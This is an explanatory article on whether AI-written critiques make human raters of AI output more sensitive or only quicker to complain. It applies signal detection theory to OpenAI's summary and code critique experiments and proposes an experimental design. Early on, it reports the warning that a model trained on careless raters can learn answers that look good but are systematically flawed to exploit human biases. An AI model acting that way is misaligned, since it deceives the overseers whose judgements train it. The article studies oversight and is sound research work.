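# Does AI critique assistance make human raters better at telling flawed work from sound work, or only readier to complain?

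## What do sensitivity and criterion mean for someone checking an AI's work?

Critique assistance means showing human raters model-written criticisms of the work they have to judge, such as a summary, a piece of code or an answer to a question. The raters read the criticisms beside the work and decide which to accept. The model that writes the criticisms is usually called the critic. Researchers at OpenAI ran the two main experiments, one on summaries in 2022 with fine-tuned GPT-3-style models and one on code in 2024 with a critic from the GPT-4 family. In both experiments, raters with help found more flaws.

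That result may mean that the raters became better at telling flawed work from sound work, or only that they became readier to complain. A rater who complains more will catch more real flaws but also object to more things that are fine. Psychologists have had tools for separating these two explanations since the 1950s, known as signal detection theory.

### Why people rate AI output, and why they miss things

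For many tasks, such as writing a summary, nobody can write down a rule that scores a model's output. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method relies on people finding it easier to evaluate an output than to produce a good one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, note that evaluating an output is usually faster and easier than demonstrating the ideal one, but they expect this advantage to run out as models improve, even for seasoned experts.

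A model trained on raters' judgments learns their mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that if raters do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are "systematically flawed in a way that exploits human biases". Conversely, a rater who marks down sound answers steers the model away from them.

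Even experienced people often miss flaws. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each example, but they still caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. After reading the reviews, the researchers concluded that the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short, then because they lacked some knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and lastly because some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

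A critic could plausibly help with all of this, because it gives the rater a specific claim to check. Saunders and colleagues base their case on the premise that it is easier to verify a bug someone has pointed out than to find one. But how much a critic helps depends on how well the rater checks, since a rater who accepts every criticism will also accept the false ones.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

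Suppose a rater with AI help writes six complaints about a summary and a rater without help writes four. Somebody has to decide whether the extra two are right, and that person reads the same text and can fall for the same plausible but mistaken criticism. Saunders and colleagues saw this problem in their own experiment, where raters who see many criticisms may occasionally accept an invalid one, and the experimenter then has no way to tell a valid criticism of a poor answer from a misleading criticism of a good one.

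Planting a flaw lets researchers check whether a rater has found it, because the person who planted it knows what it is. In the summary experiment, labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and wrote down the criticism a careful reader should make. In the code experiment, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded an explanation of each.

McAleese and colleagues give further reasons for using this method. Contractors may struggle to verify a free-form criticism that makes an obscure claim, and they may not notice when a criticism omits something important. Style also influences their preferences. Many unaltered answers contain no severe problem, so a critic has little to find in them. A drawback is that the planted bugs in the study were harder for people to catch, and on average more severe, than the model-made bugs that earlier raters had reported.

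An experimenter can plant flaws in work and measure how often raters find them. To measure how the same raters judge sound work, the experimenter also needs samples without flaws.

### The theory from the beginning

Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, studied people trying to detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Green and Swets (1966), in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, set out the underlying theory of statistical decisions and applied it across the study of the senses. The theory soon spread to other fields because it fits any task in which a person must sort two kinds of thing on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list recognition memory, jury decisions and industrial inspection among its uses. Industrial inspectors separate acceptable from unacceptable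 products, which is close to what a rater of AI output does.

A rater gives one verdict on each item in a set that contains both flawed and sound work. The hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the rater flags. The two rates have different denominators, and one can change without the other changing.

In the theory, each item gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong, which can be pictured as a position on a line. Flawed items lie further along the line on average, but they overlap with sound ones, because a correct function written in an unfamiliar way can look suspicious and a summary with a serious error can read smoothly. The rater picks a point on the line, called the criterion, and flags everything beyond it.

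Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. Sensitivity is then measured by d' ("d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d' of 0 means that the rater cannot tell flawed work from sound work.

Nobody can observe the evidence inside a rater's head, but H and F are enough to reconstruct the picture. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the rater flags a share F of the sound items, the criterion must lie −z(F) standard deviations above the average of the sound group. If the rater flags a share H of the flawed items, the criterion lies z(H) standard deviations below the average of the flawed group. Adding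 the two distances gives the gap between the averages:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The position of the criterion has its own measure, c, which is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

At c = 0 the rater has no bias towards or against flagging. A rater with a positive c wants strong evidence before flagging, while one with a negative c flags readily. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov that is useful for checking the signs, H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085, so z(H) is 1.5, z(F) is −0.5, d' is 2 and c is −0.5. That observer discriminates well and is also biased towards answering "yes".

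### One rise in the hit rate, several explanations

Suppose a rater working alone flags 40% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones. The formulas give d' of about 1.03 and c of about 0.77, so the rater has moderate sensitivity and a fairly strict criterion. The experimenter then supplies a critic's comments, and the hit rate rises to 60%. What that rise means depends on how many of the sound items the rater now flags.

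| Situation | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| With help, no extra false alarms | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With help, some extra false alarms | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| With help, criterion moved and nothing else | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| With help, many extra false alarms | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

If F stayed at 0.10, the rater became considerably better at telling the two kinds of item apart. If F rose to about 0.22, the rater is as good at this as before and only flags items more readily. If F rose to 0.30, the rater got worse on this measure, even though the hit rate went up by half. An experimenter who used only flawed items would see a 60% hit rate in all three cases, so the design has to include sound items to distinguish them.

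Overall accuracy and the criterion measure c can also mislead. In a pile with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the rater working alone gives the correct verdict 65% of the time. A pure change of criterion raises that to 69%, even though the rater is no better at telling flawed items from sound ones, because the original criterion was too strict for a pile of that mix. In the second row of the table, c falls even though the rater flags no more sound items than before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint has moved. Measured from the average of the sound group, the criterion has not shifted.

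The same question arises in other fields. Stanislaw and Todorov report that hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more but also increases false memories, so researchers had to ask whether hypnotized people remember better or merely report things they are unsure of. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they say "faulty" less readily. A remedy for that reluctance would fail if the cause were instead declining sensitivity.

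### What makes a rater stricter or looser

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, names two things that move the criterion: how common the observer believes the signal to be, and what each kind of error costs. Both come into the same rule. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the item is flawed, divided by how probable it is if the item is sound. An ideal observer flags the item when

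likelihood ratio ≥ (share of sound items / share of flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Critique assistance could easily affect the right-hand side. A rater who sees a list of alleged problems beside every item may conclude that problems are common, and instructions to be thorough may make a miss feel worse than a false alarm. If the rater in the example cares equally about both errors, the figures for working alone fit someone who expects about 31% of the items to be flawed, and the figures for a pure change of criterion fit someone who expects about 43%. That modest change would raise the hit rate from 40% to 60% without the rater having learned anything about any particular item. Landy notes that real observers typically move the criterion in the right direction, but not as far as would be optimal in theory.

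### Practical limits of the measure

Sound items are harder to obtain than flawed ones. An experimenter can put an error into a summary but cannot easily certify that an untouched summary has none. If a supposedly sound summary has a real flaw, a rater's correct objection to it is counted as a false alarm. The experimenter also needs about 140 sound items in each condition to tell an F of 0.10 from an F of 0.22 with a conventional test (5% significance, 80% power), assuming independent ratings. With very few sound items, a rater may flag none of them, which makes z(F) infinite. For such cases, Landy recommends adding half a trial to each cell of the results.

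d' also assumes that the evidence from flawed items is spread as widely as the evidence from sound items. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and it is doubtful for AI output because some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible, which would spread the flawed group out. If the evidence from flawed items varies one and a half times as much as the evidence from sound items, a pure change of criterion that raises H from 0.40 to 0.60 also raises F from 0.10 to about 0.30. This is the last row of the table, where d' appeared to fall. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot show whether the spreads are equal, but graded ratings can, because each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion with its own pair of H and F. Other indices, such as the area under the curve through those pairs, depend less on the assumption, but d' is good enough to distinguish better detection of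 flaws from a greater readiness to complain.

### When raters write complaints instead of giving verdicts

So far the rater has given one verdict per item. In the experiments on critique assistance, raters mostly wrote criticisms instead, as many as they saw fit, which changes what an experimenter can count.

In a yes-or-no task, a rater can raise only one false alarm per sound item, so 10 flags on 100 sound items give a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10. A rater who writes freely about the same item can make any number of false complaints, and nobody can count the ones the rater could have made but didn't. The false-alarm rate for complaints therefore has no denominator, so neither F nor d' can be calculated.

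One solution is to score each item as a whole, counting a false alarm whenever a sound item draws any complaint. This works if raters leave some items alone, but works badly if they criticize nearly everything. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then both approach 1, and a remark about a variable name counts as much as a claim that the program deletes the wrong file.

The other way is to use precision, the share of a rater's complaints that are valid. Its denominator is the number of complaints the rater actually made, which anyone can count. McAleese and colleagues informally describe a more precise critic as one whose claims are each more likely to be true, and a critic with better recall as one more likely to catch a given bug. They found throughout their work that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but they note that a long list is also more likely to contain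 a nitpick.

Precision is an imperfect stand-in for F, partly because it depends on how many of the items are flawed. The rater in the example, working alone on 100 flawed and 100 sound items, raises 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 80%. With 20 flawed and 180 sound items, the same rater raises 8 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, a precision of 31%, although sensitivity and criterion are unchanged. Comparing precision with and without help is therefore fair only if both groups of raters see the same material. Experimenters also have to decide in advance how to treat nitpicks, because if true but trivial remarks count as valid, a rater can become much fussier without losing precision.

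### Why a looser criterion should lower precision

If AI critiques only loosen a rater's criterion, precision, the share of flagged items that are actually flawed, should fall. The rater still flags everything they would have flagged before, but also flags items with slightly weaker evidence against them.

In the example, with 100 flawed and 100 sound items, a pure change of criterion takes the rater from 40 correct and 10 wrong flags to 60 correct and 22 wrong ones. Precision falls from 80% to 73% overall, but only 20 of the 32 additional flags (63%) are correct. One can calculate why from Landy's standard model, in which the likelihood ratio at evidence x, measured from the average of the sound group, is exp(d'x − d'²/2). This ratio is about 2.2 at the old criterion and about 1.3 at the new one, so an item between the two has a chance of between 57% and 69% of being flawed.

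The 63% is the marginal precision: the share of valid complaints among the extra ones that come with assistance. For complaints the calculation is

marginal precision = (valid complaints with help − valid complaints without) / (all complaints with help − all complaints without)

Suppose that raters alone make 100 complaints, 75 of them valid, and raters with help make 150 complaints on the same material, 105 of them valid. Precision falls only slightly, from 75% to 70%. Marginal precision, the increase in valid complaints divided by the increase in all complaints, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. This is more useful to someone deciding whether to introduce a critic, because it describes what the critic adds. However, it is calculated from totals, so it doesn't identify 50 particular extra complaints, and raters with help may also have dropped some complaints that they would have made alone. When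 the two totals are close together, the ratio is unstable and means little.

Steady precision alongside a rise in valid complaints is therefore evidence that the rater did more than loosen the criterion, though the criterion may have loosened too. In the third row of the table, the rater raises 60 correct and 15 wrong flags, so precision is still 80%. Sensitivity has risen from 1.03 to 1.29, about half the increase there would have been with no extra false alarms, and the criterion has also loosened.

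All of this assumes that raters make their best-supported complaints first and that later ones rest on weaker evidence. This is true in the standard model because the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the evidence, but it may not be true of real raters. If a rater has no idea which complaints are sound, their precision will be equally poor however many they make. More important for the experiments on code, a rater may stop writing because they are tired or feel they have done enough, even though they could still make good complaints. McAleese and colleagues said their contractors fell behind the models mainly because the contractors wrote short reviews. If such a rater is persuaded to work for another twenty minutes, the extra complaints may be as good as the first ones, in which case precision will hold steady even though the rater judges each piece of evidence exactly as before.

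## Which parts of a rater's work can a critique change?

Standard signal detection theory starts after the evidence has reached the observer, but a code reviewer first has to look in the right place. Critique assistance may change where raters look, how they interpret what they see, or how readily they report a flaw. Any of these changes can raise the hit rate.

### Searching, judging and reporting

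*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes airport screening as a search followed by a decision. An officer can miss a knife by never looking at that part of the bag, or by looking at the knife and taking it for something harmless. Raters who write complaints have a third step, deciding whether a suspicion is worth reporting.

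Suppose a reviewer is checking a function that fails on an empty list. The reviewer may never think about empty lists, which is a failure of search. They may think about them but wrongly conclude that a library handles the case, which is a failure of judgement. Or they may suspect the bug but leave it out of the review, because they are not sure enough or because explaining it would take ten minutes.

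A critique can affect how a rater searches for problems, judges them and reports them. It points to a particular problem, so the rater doesn't have to find it alone. It may give a reason or a test case that makes the problem easier to judge, although a plausible argument for a false complaint makes judging harder. It also saves the rater the effort of writing up the complaint. In terms of the theory, searching and judging determine sensitivity, and the criterion governs reporting.

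An experiment by Sterchi and his co-authors suggests that people can change the later steps while searching much as before. They asked 31 airport security officers to inspect 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks the officers worked as they would at a checkpoint. In others they were told to clear a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten officers who barely changed how often they flagged bags. Among the rest, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90% under the second instruction, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking showed that the officers looked at the familiar items about as often under both instructions (71% and 74% of the images), but their correct decisions on harmless bags took an average of 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8.

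### A simple model of assistance

Suppose an answer has one planted flaw, which a rater working alone finds with probability h. The critic names the flaw with probability q, and the rater accepts a valid suggestion with probability a_v. The critic also makes m false suggestions per answer, and the rater accepts each with probability a_i. Without help, the rater makes f false complaints per answer.

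The rater misses the flaw only if their own search fails and the critic's suggestion also comes to nothing, either because the critic did not name the flaw or because the rater rejected the suggestion. If these events are independent,

H = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − q·a_v)

false complaints per answer = f + m·a_i

For illustration, let h be 0.27, q 0.5, a_v 0.6, f 0.23 and m 2. The table compares a rater who accepts one false suggestion in ten with a rater who accepts six in ten. It treats the planted flaw as the only valid complaint about the answer.

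| Situation | H | False complaints per answer | Precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 0.27 | 0.23 | 54% | – |
| With critic, a_i = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 53% | 52% |
| With critic, a_i = 0.6 | 0.49 | 1.43 | 25% | 15% |

The hit rate is the same for both values of a_i because a_i does not appear in the formula for H. The rater in the last row accepts valid and false suggestions equally often, and so cannot tell them apart, yet finds almost twice as many planted flaws as before.

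A rater who accepts only one false suggestion in ten has not necessarily become a better judge. Suppose that a rater working alone notices 45% of the flaws and correctly judges and reports 60% of those, so that h is 0.27. If the same rater accepts 60% of the critic's valid suggestions, they are judging and reporting exactly as well as before, and the critic has done some of the searching for them.

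The value of H depends on the independence assumption. H is only 0.41 if the critic's finds include every flaw the rater would have found anyway, and 0.57 if the critic names only flaws the rater would have missed. The formula also assumes that raters judge a flaw they had already noticed and dismissed as if for the first time. If they always dismissed it again, H would be about 0.44.

The model also holds h and f fixed, but real critiques may change them. A rater who reads a list of problems may look harder for others, or may decide that the critic has done the work and stop looking. A rater who stopped looking entirely would have h and f at zero. With a_i at 0.1, that rater would still find 30% of the flaws and make 0.2 false complaints per answer, which is slightly better on both counts than the rater working alone.

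### Loosening the criterion only where the critic points

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model of how people work with automatic alarms. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that the aid gives its judgment first, and the person then sets a criterion, the amount of evidence they need before flagging. They need less evidence than they otherwise would after an alarm, and more when there is no alarm.

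The pair's hit rate then combines the flawed items that the aid caught with those that it missed:

H(pair) = H(aid) × H(person, after an alarm) + (1 − H(aid)) × H(person, no alarm)

The pair's false-alarm rate uses the same formula as its hit rate, with false-alarm rates in place of hit rates. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives both formulas for a person who sets the two criteria as well as possible.

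If a critic comments on every answer, the rater learns nothing from the fact that it commented. The useful information is which passages it comments on, so for critiques it makes sense to treat each passage, such as a line of code or a sentence of a summary, as a separate item.

The rater from the earlier example, working alone, flags 40% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d' of 1.03. On items where the critic reports a problem, this rater now uses the looser criterion and flags 60% of flawed items and 22% of sound ones. They judge all other items as before.

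| Critic | H of the pair | F of the pair | d' of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| Points to 70% of flawed and 30% of sound passages | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| Points to half of each | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The rater behaves the same way with both critics. The rater's own d' is 1.03 both among the passages the critic points to and among the others. With the informative critic, the rater and critic together still discriminate better than the rater alone, because the looser criterion applies to most of the flawed passages and few of the sound ones. With the uninformative critic, the same loosening slightly lowers their combined d'.

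The rater in the example could gain more. If half the passages were flawed and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best pair of criteria would raise d' to about 1.35. Those criteria would be about 1.65 standard deviations apart, compared with about 0.5 in the example.

Experiments show a similar shortfall. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in which 113 people in all judged whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange. In some blocks an aid gave its verdict first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. Across the three experiments the aid raised d' by about 0.54. Participants moved their criterion toward the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Their d' with the aid was 0.69 below the best a person with two criteria could achieve. It was even 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to whichever was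 more sensitive, themselves or the aid.

These results do not prove that people use two criteria. Someone who copies the aid on some trials and ignores it on the rest will also flag more often where it points. Bartlett and McCarley found that this explanation fitted their data about as well, but they preferred the contingent-criterion model, mainly because it implied more consistent behaviour from one person to the next. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later found that a mixture, in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the aid outright, fitted better than either explanation alone.

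Unlike a rater who defers to the critique, a rater who has only shifted the criterion will still reject a suggestion when their own reading of the passage strongly contradicts it.

The quality of the aid also matters, though people respond to it less than they should. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If raters treat critics the same way, they will make relatively poor use of a good critic on difficult work, where they need it most.

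### Whose sensitivity has improved?

Under the contingent-criterion account, the hit rate can be higher both because the rater's criterion has loosened in some cases and because the sensitivity of the rater and critic as a pair has risen. Anyone who claims that critique assistance improves sensitivity therefore has to specify whether they mean the rater's own sensitivity or the pair's.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person can gain at most from an aid that gives only a yes-or-no signal. Their approximation is

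d'(pair) ≤ √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 0.3 × d'(person) × d'(aid))

If the person and the aid each have a d' of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d' of 0.5, the pair can reach only about 1.08, and a person who trusts such an aid too much may do worse than alone. If the aid has a d' of 2, the limit is about 2.06, so the person adds very little. These figures assume that the person and the aid err independently. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the two will often rely on related information, which reduces the benefit. Such overlap seems likely when a critic and a rater read the same text, since a well-written falsehood can mislead both.

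An experimenter can use the formula to check whether a critic's yes-or-no signal could explain a rater's whole gain. In the earlier example, the rater found more flaws without raising more false alarms, and d' rose from 1.03 to 1.53. To produce that rise through the signal alone, the critic would need a d' of about 1.3, which is higher than the rater's unaided 1.03. If the critic scored lower when tested alone, the rater must also have become better at searching or judging.

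A critique could well help raters tell flawed work from sound work, because it shows where the problem is and usually why it is a problem, and the rater can check both. Meyer and Kuchar describe an older experiment in which people looked for a slightly longer line among sixteen, arranged in four groups. A cue helped them only if it showed which group to look in, rather than just that there was a longer line somewhere.

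An experimenter can separately measure whether raters check the reasons by treating each suggestion as an item. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and accepting an incorrect one is a false alarm. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond AI advice* to reanalyse ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements with AI advice, for example about skin cancer or faked videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a low d' of about 0.43 and a strict criterion for accepting advice. When the AI also explained its judgement, people did not consistently get better at telling good advice from bad.

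In the model of assistance above, a_v and a_i are the rates at which a rater accepts valid and false critiques. A rater who accepts 60% of valid critiques and 10% of false ones has a d' of 1.53 for telling them apart, while a rater who accepts 60% of both has a d' of 0. Even if the rater's d' for critiques stays at zero, the rater and critic together can become better at telling flawed work from sound work, provided the critic is right often enough.

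### What each explanation predicts

The possible effects of a critique are easiest to tell apart when the critic misses a flaw or when the critique was written for different work. The table compares four explanations for a higher hit rate, each considered on its own.

| Explanation | Flaws the critic names | Flaws the critic misses | False complaints | Effect of critiques written for another answer |
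|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flag more readily everywhere | More found | More found | More, including many that the critic never suggested | About the same as real critiques |
| Raters copy the critic's suggestions without checking | Many more found | No change | More, nearly all copied | Hardly any extra hits, many false complaints |
| Raters check the critic's suggestions well | More found | No change | Few extra | Very little |
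| Raters search harder because they have seen criticism | More found | More found | Extra complaints about as reliable as the rater's usual ones | Some extra hits |

Several of these effects may occur together. The column on missed flaws is useful because many experiments already produce the data needed to fill it in. An experimenter only has to separate the planted flaws the critic identified from those it missed, then compare how often raters with and without help found the missed ones. If assisted raters found fewer of them, they have probably started to rely on the critic instead of looking for flaws themselves.

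However, a critic tends to miss the harder flaws, so the right comparison for raters' success on those flaws is other raters' success on the same flaws, not success on the flaws the critic named.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experimenter needs flawed items and sound items from the same source, and assigns both kinds at random to five conditions:

- no assistance;
- the critic's real critiques;
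- critiques that the critic wrote for another answer to the same question;
- false critiques only;
- no critiques, but an instruction to flag problems more readily.

Critiques written for another answer keep the length and tone of real assistance but contain little information about the work under review. If raters flag more work with these critiques than with no assistance, the extra flags come from the mere presence of criticism. The difference between the results with these critiques and with real ones shows what the critic's information adds. Berger and colleagues include a similar condition from an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which participants saw the AI's verdict with a random heatmap instead of a real explanation. The answer that a critique is borrowed from should resemble the one under review, or raters will immediately see that the comments don't belong. Someone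 must also check that none of the borrowed criticisms happens to be true of the answer under review.

The condition with only false critiques measures a_i directly, because the experimenter knows that every suggestion is wrong. On flawed items, it also shows whether false suggestions distract raters from the real flaw. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* made a related comparison with software that marks possible cancers. People raised more false alarms when the software marked the wrong thing than when it marked nothing.

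Raters who are told to flag more readily show what a change of criterion alone can achieve. If real critiques produce no better combination of hits and false alarms than this instruction, the developer could save the money spent on the critic.

In the experiment by Sterchi and his co-authors, d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones when the officers flagged more readily. The researchers attribute the fall to the evidence varying more for bags with prohibited items than for harmless bags. In an experiment on critiques, the same problem could make the instruction look worse than it is, and so make real critiques look better by comparison.

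They recommend a measure that allows for unequal variation:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from sound items divided by the spread from flawed ones. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier studies of baggage screening, sensitivity did not change significantly under the new instruction. In a second experiment, 124 officers also rated their confidence in each decision, and these ratings put s between 0.5 and 0.6. This value may not apply to code or summaries, so raters should give a confidence rating with every verdict to let the experimenter estimate s for that material.

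Raters should also name the flaw. Otherwise, a rater who flags a flawed answer for the wrong reason counts as having detected the flaw. Recording how long each review takes and which parts of the work the rater opened would help distinguish raters who search harder from raters who flag work more readily.

### How many items the experiment needs

The sampling variance of z(p), when p comes from n independent verdicts, is approximately

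p(1 − p) / (n × φ²)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(p). The variance of d' is the sum of two such terms, one for H and one for F. With H at 0.40 and F at 0.10, it is about 4.53/n, for n flawed and n sound items. With H at 0.60 and F still at 0.10, it is the same.

To detect the rise from 1.03 to 1.53 at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the experimenter needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4.53 + 4.53) / 0.507² ≈ 280

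flawed items and as many sound ones in each condition. This is for a large gain with no extra false alarms. If assistance also raised F to 0.15, so that d' rose only to 1.29, the experimenter would need about 970 of each.

Five conditions, each with 280 flawed and 280 sound items, require 2,800 reviews. Contractors in the 2024 code experiment took a median of around fifty minutes per review. At that rate, the reviews would take more than 2,300 hours.

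The calculation also treats every verdict as independent, although verdicts from the same rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater reviews 20 items of each kind in one condition, and a rater's verdicts have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the required number nearly doubles, to about 550 of each kind. Having every rater work under several conditions would offset some of that increase, but raters may carry habits from one condition to the next. For example, a rater told to flag everything suspicious may keep doing so after the instruction changes.

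Measuring how many false suggestions raters accept requires far fewer answers than comparing their sensitivity. An experimenter needs only about 15 answers per condition to distinguish 0.43 false complaints per answer from 1.43 if the complaints are independent, and perhaps several dozen after allowing for differences between raters. An experimenter with a small budget could therefore start with the false critiques and find out whether raters check the critic's claims before running the full comparison of sensitivity.

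## What did the experiments on summaries and other text find?

The main experiment on text, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, included only two of the five conditions described above, one with no assistance and one with the critic's real critiques. Some of the summaries contained planted flaws, and the people who planted them checked the raters' complaints, so we can estimate how many of the extra complaints were false.

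### How the summary experiment worked

The raters, contractors whom OpenAI calls labelers, judged short answers to requests such as "Summarize the story's setting". The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. The researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), which were longer than those they had trained the critic on. They expected critiques to help more with longer passages.

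Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one and a labeler wrote an honest one. The same labeler then wrote a misleading one, aiming for a serious flaw that a reader would take a long time to notice. In one honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take a girl's father in the winter of 1990, and in the misleading one they came for her mother. Other misleading summaries left out an important detail.

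Six labelers who had not seen the text before worked on each question. Each saw one of the three kinds of summary, either with or without AI help. They had to write as many different criticisms as they could, grade each one from minor to critical, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit, and the instructions told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Such instructions push people towards a loose standard for what counts as a flaw, even when they work without AI help.

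Labelers with help also saw up to eight critiques from a GPT-3-style model trained to imitate critiques written by the same pool of labelers. Each critique had a helpfulness score beside it, the model's own estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. Labelers could press a button to copy a critique into the form and edit it. The researchers made the model write critiques even for perfect summaries.

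### More complaints in about the same time

Labelers with AI help made about 50% more complaints than labelers without it. Most of these were AI critiques they added with the button, and they edited only 15.3% of those. They used about as many AI critiques as labelers working alone wrote complaints in total, so they wrote only about half as many complaints of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, because they had no reason to describe a flaw that was already on the list. The figures do not show whether they also searched less.

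In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques.

| Critiques shown | Complaints per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Labelers who saw eight critiques made 77% more complaints than those who saw none, but took the same time, so the critiques probably didn't make them search harder. The second four critiques added almost as many complaints as the first four. That steady rise could come from labelers carefully checking each suggestion, or from labelers accepting a fixed share of suggestions without checking any. Nobody judged whether the complaints in this trial were valid.

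In the main experiment, the largest increases were in minor complaints and in complaints that a summary had left something out. Labelers with help also made more complaints that they graded major or critical, and somewhat more about inaccuracies. Some of the critic's suggestions were plainly nitpicks. Of its eight critiques of a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family, four were requests for her children's names in slightly different words, and a labeler marked all four as helpful.

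### What the authors of the misleading summaries found

Saunders and colleagues asked the labeler who wrote each misleading summary whether the other labelers had named the planted flaw, and whether each of their remaining complaints was valid. The table gives the results, with one standard error after the ± sign. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| For each misleading summary | Without help | With help |
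|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid complaints | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| All complaints | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| False complaints | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Dividing the valid complaints by the precision gives the total: 0.62 / 0.73 is 0.85, and 0.96 / 0.71 is 1.35. The rest are false complaints, which rose by about 70%, from 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Valid complaints rose by 55%. The marginal precision is

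(0.96 − 0.62) / (1.35 − 0.85) ≈ 68%

so about two in three of the extra complaints were valid.

These figures are imprecise. If the results were independent, a standard error of five percentage points implies that each condition had roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries. With so few, the standard error of the marginal precision is about 13 points. The true change in precision could range from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 11.

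### Could a looser criterion explain the result?

A looser criterion alone should have lowered precision. The size of the drop depends on how many points in a summary a labeler might wrongly object to. The table shows the expected results if evidence for these points follows the standard model and the criterion moved just far enough to raise the hit rate from 27% to 45%, a shift of about 0.49 standard deviations. It uses the measured value of 0.96 for valid complaints.

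| Openings for a false complaint, per summary | False complaints predicted | Precision predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 59% |

The actual results, 0.39 false complaints and a precision of 71%, match the first row. But a labeler could surely make more than one mistaken objection to a paragraph about a long text, so the labelers probably did something better than loosen their criterion.

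The evidence for this is weak, however. If the true hit rates were 30% and 42%, both within one standard error of the measured rates, a pure change of criterion with five openings would predict 0.43 false complaints, which an experiment of this size could not distinguish from 0.39.

Labelers could also have kept their precision by copying a fairly good critic. Saunders and colleagues print ten randomly chosen model-written summaries with the critic's 70 comments, 39 of which (56%) labelers marked as helpful. If the labelers' own complaints in the main experiment were as reliable as before, about 70% of the critiques they used on misleading summaries were valid. That is higher than 56%, so they may have chosen better than at random. But the critic may also have made more valid points about misleading summaries, since each of those had a serious flaw.

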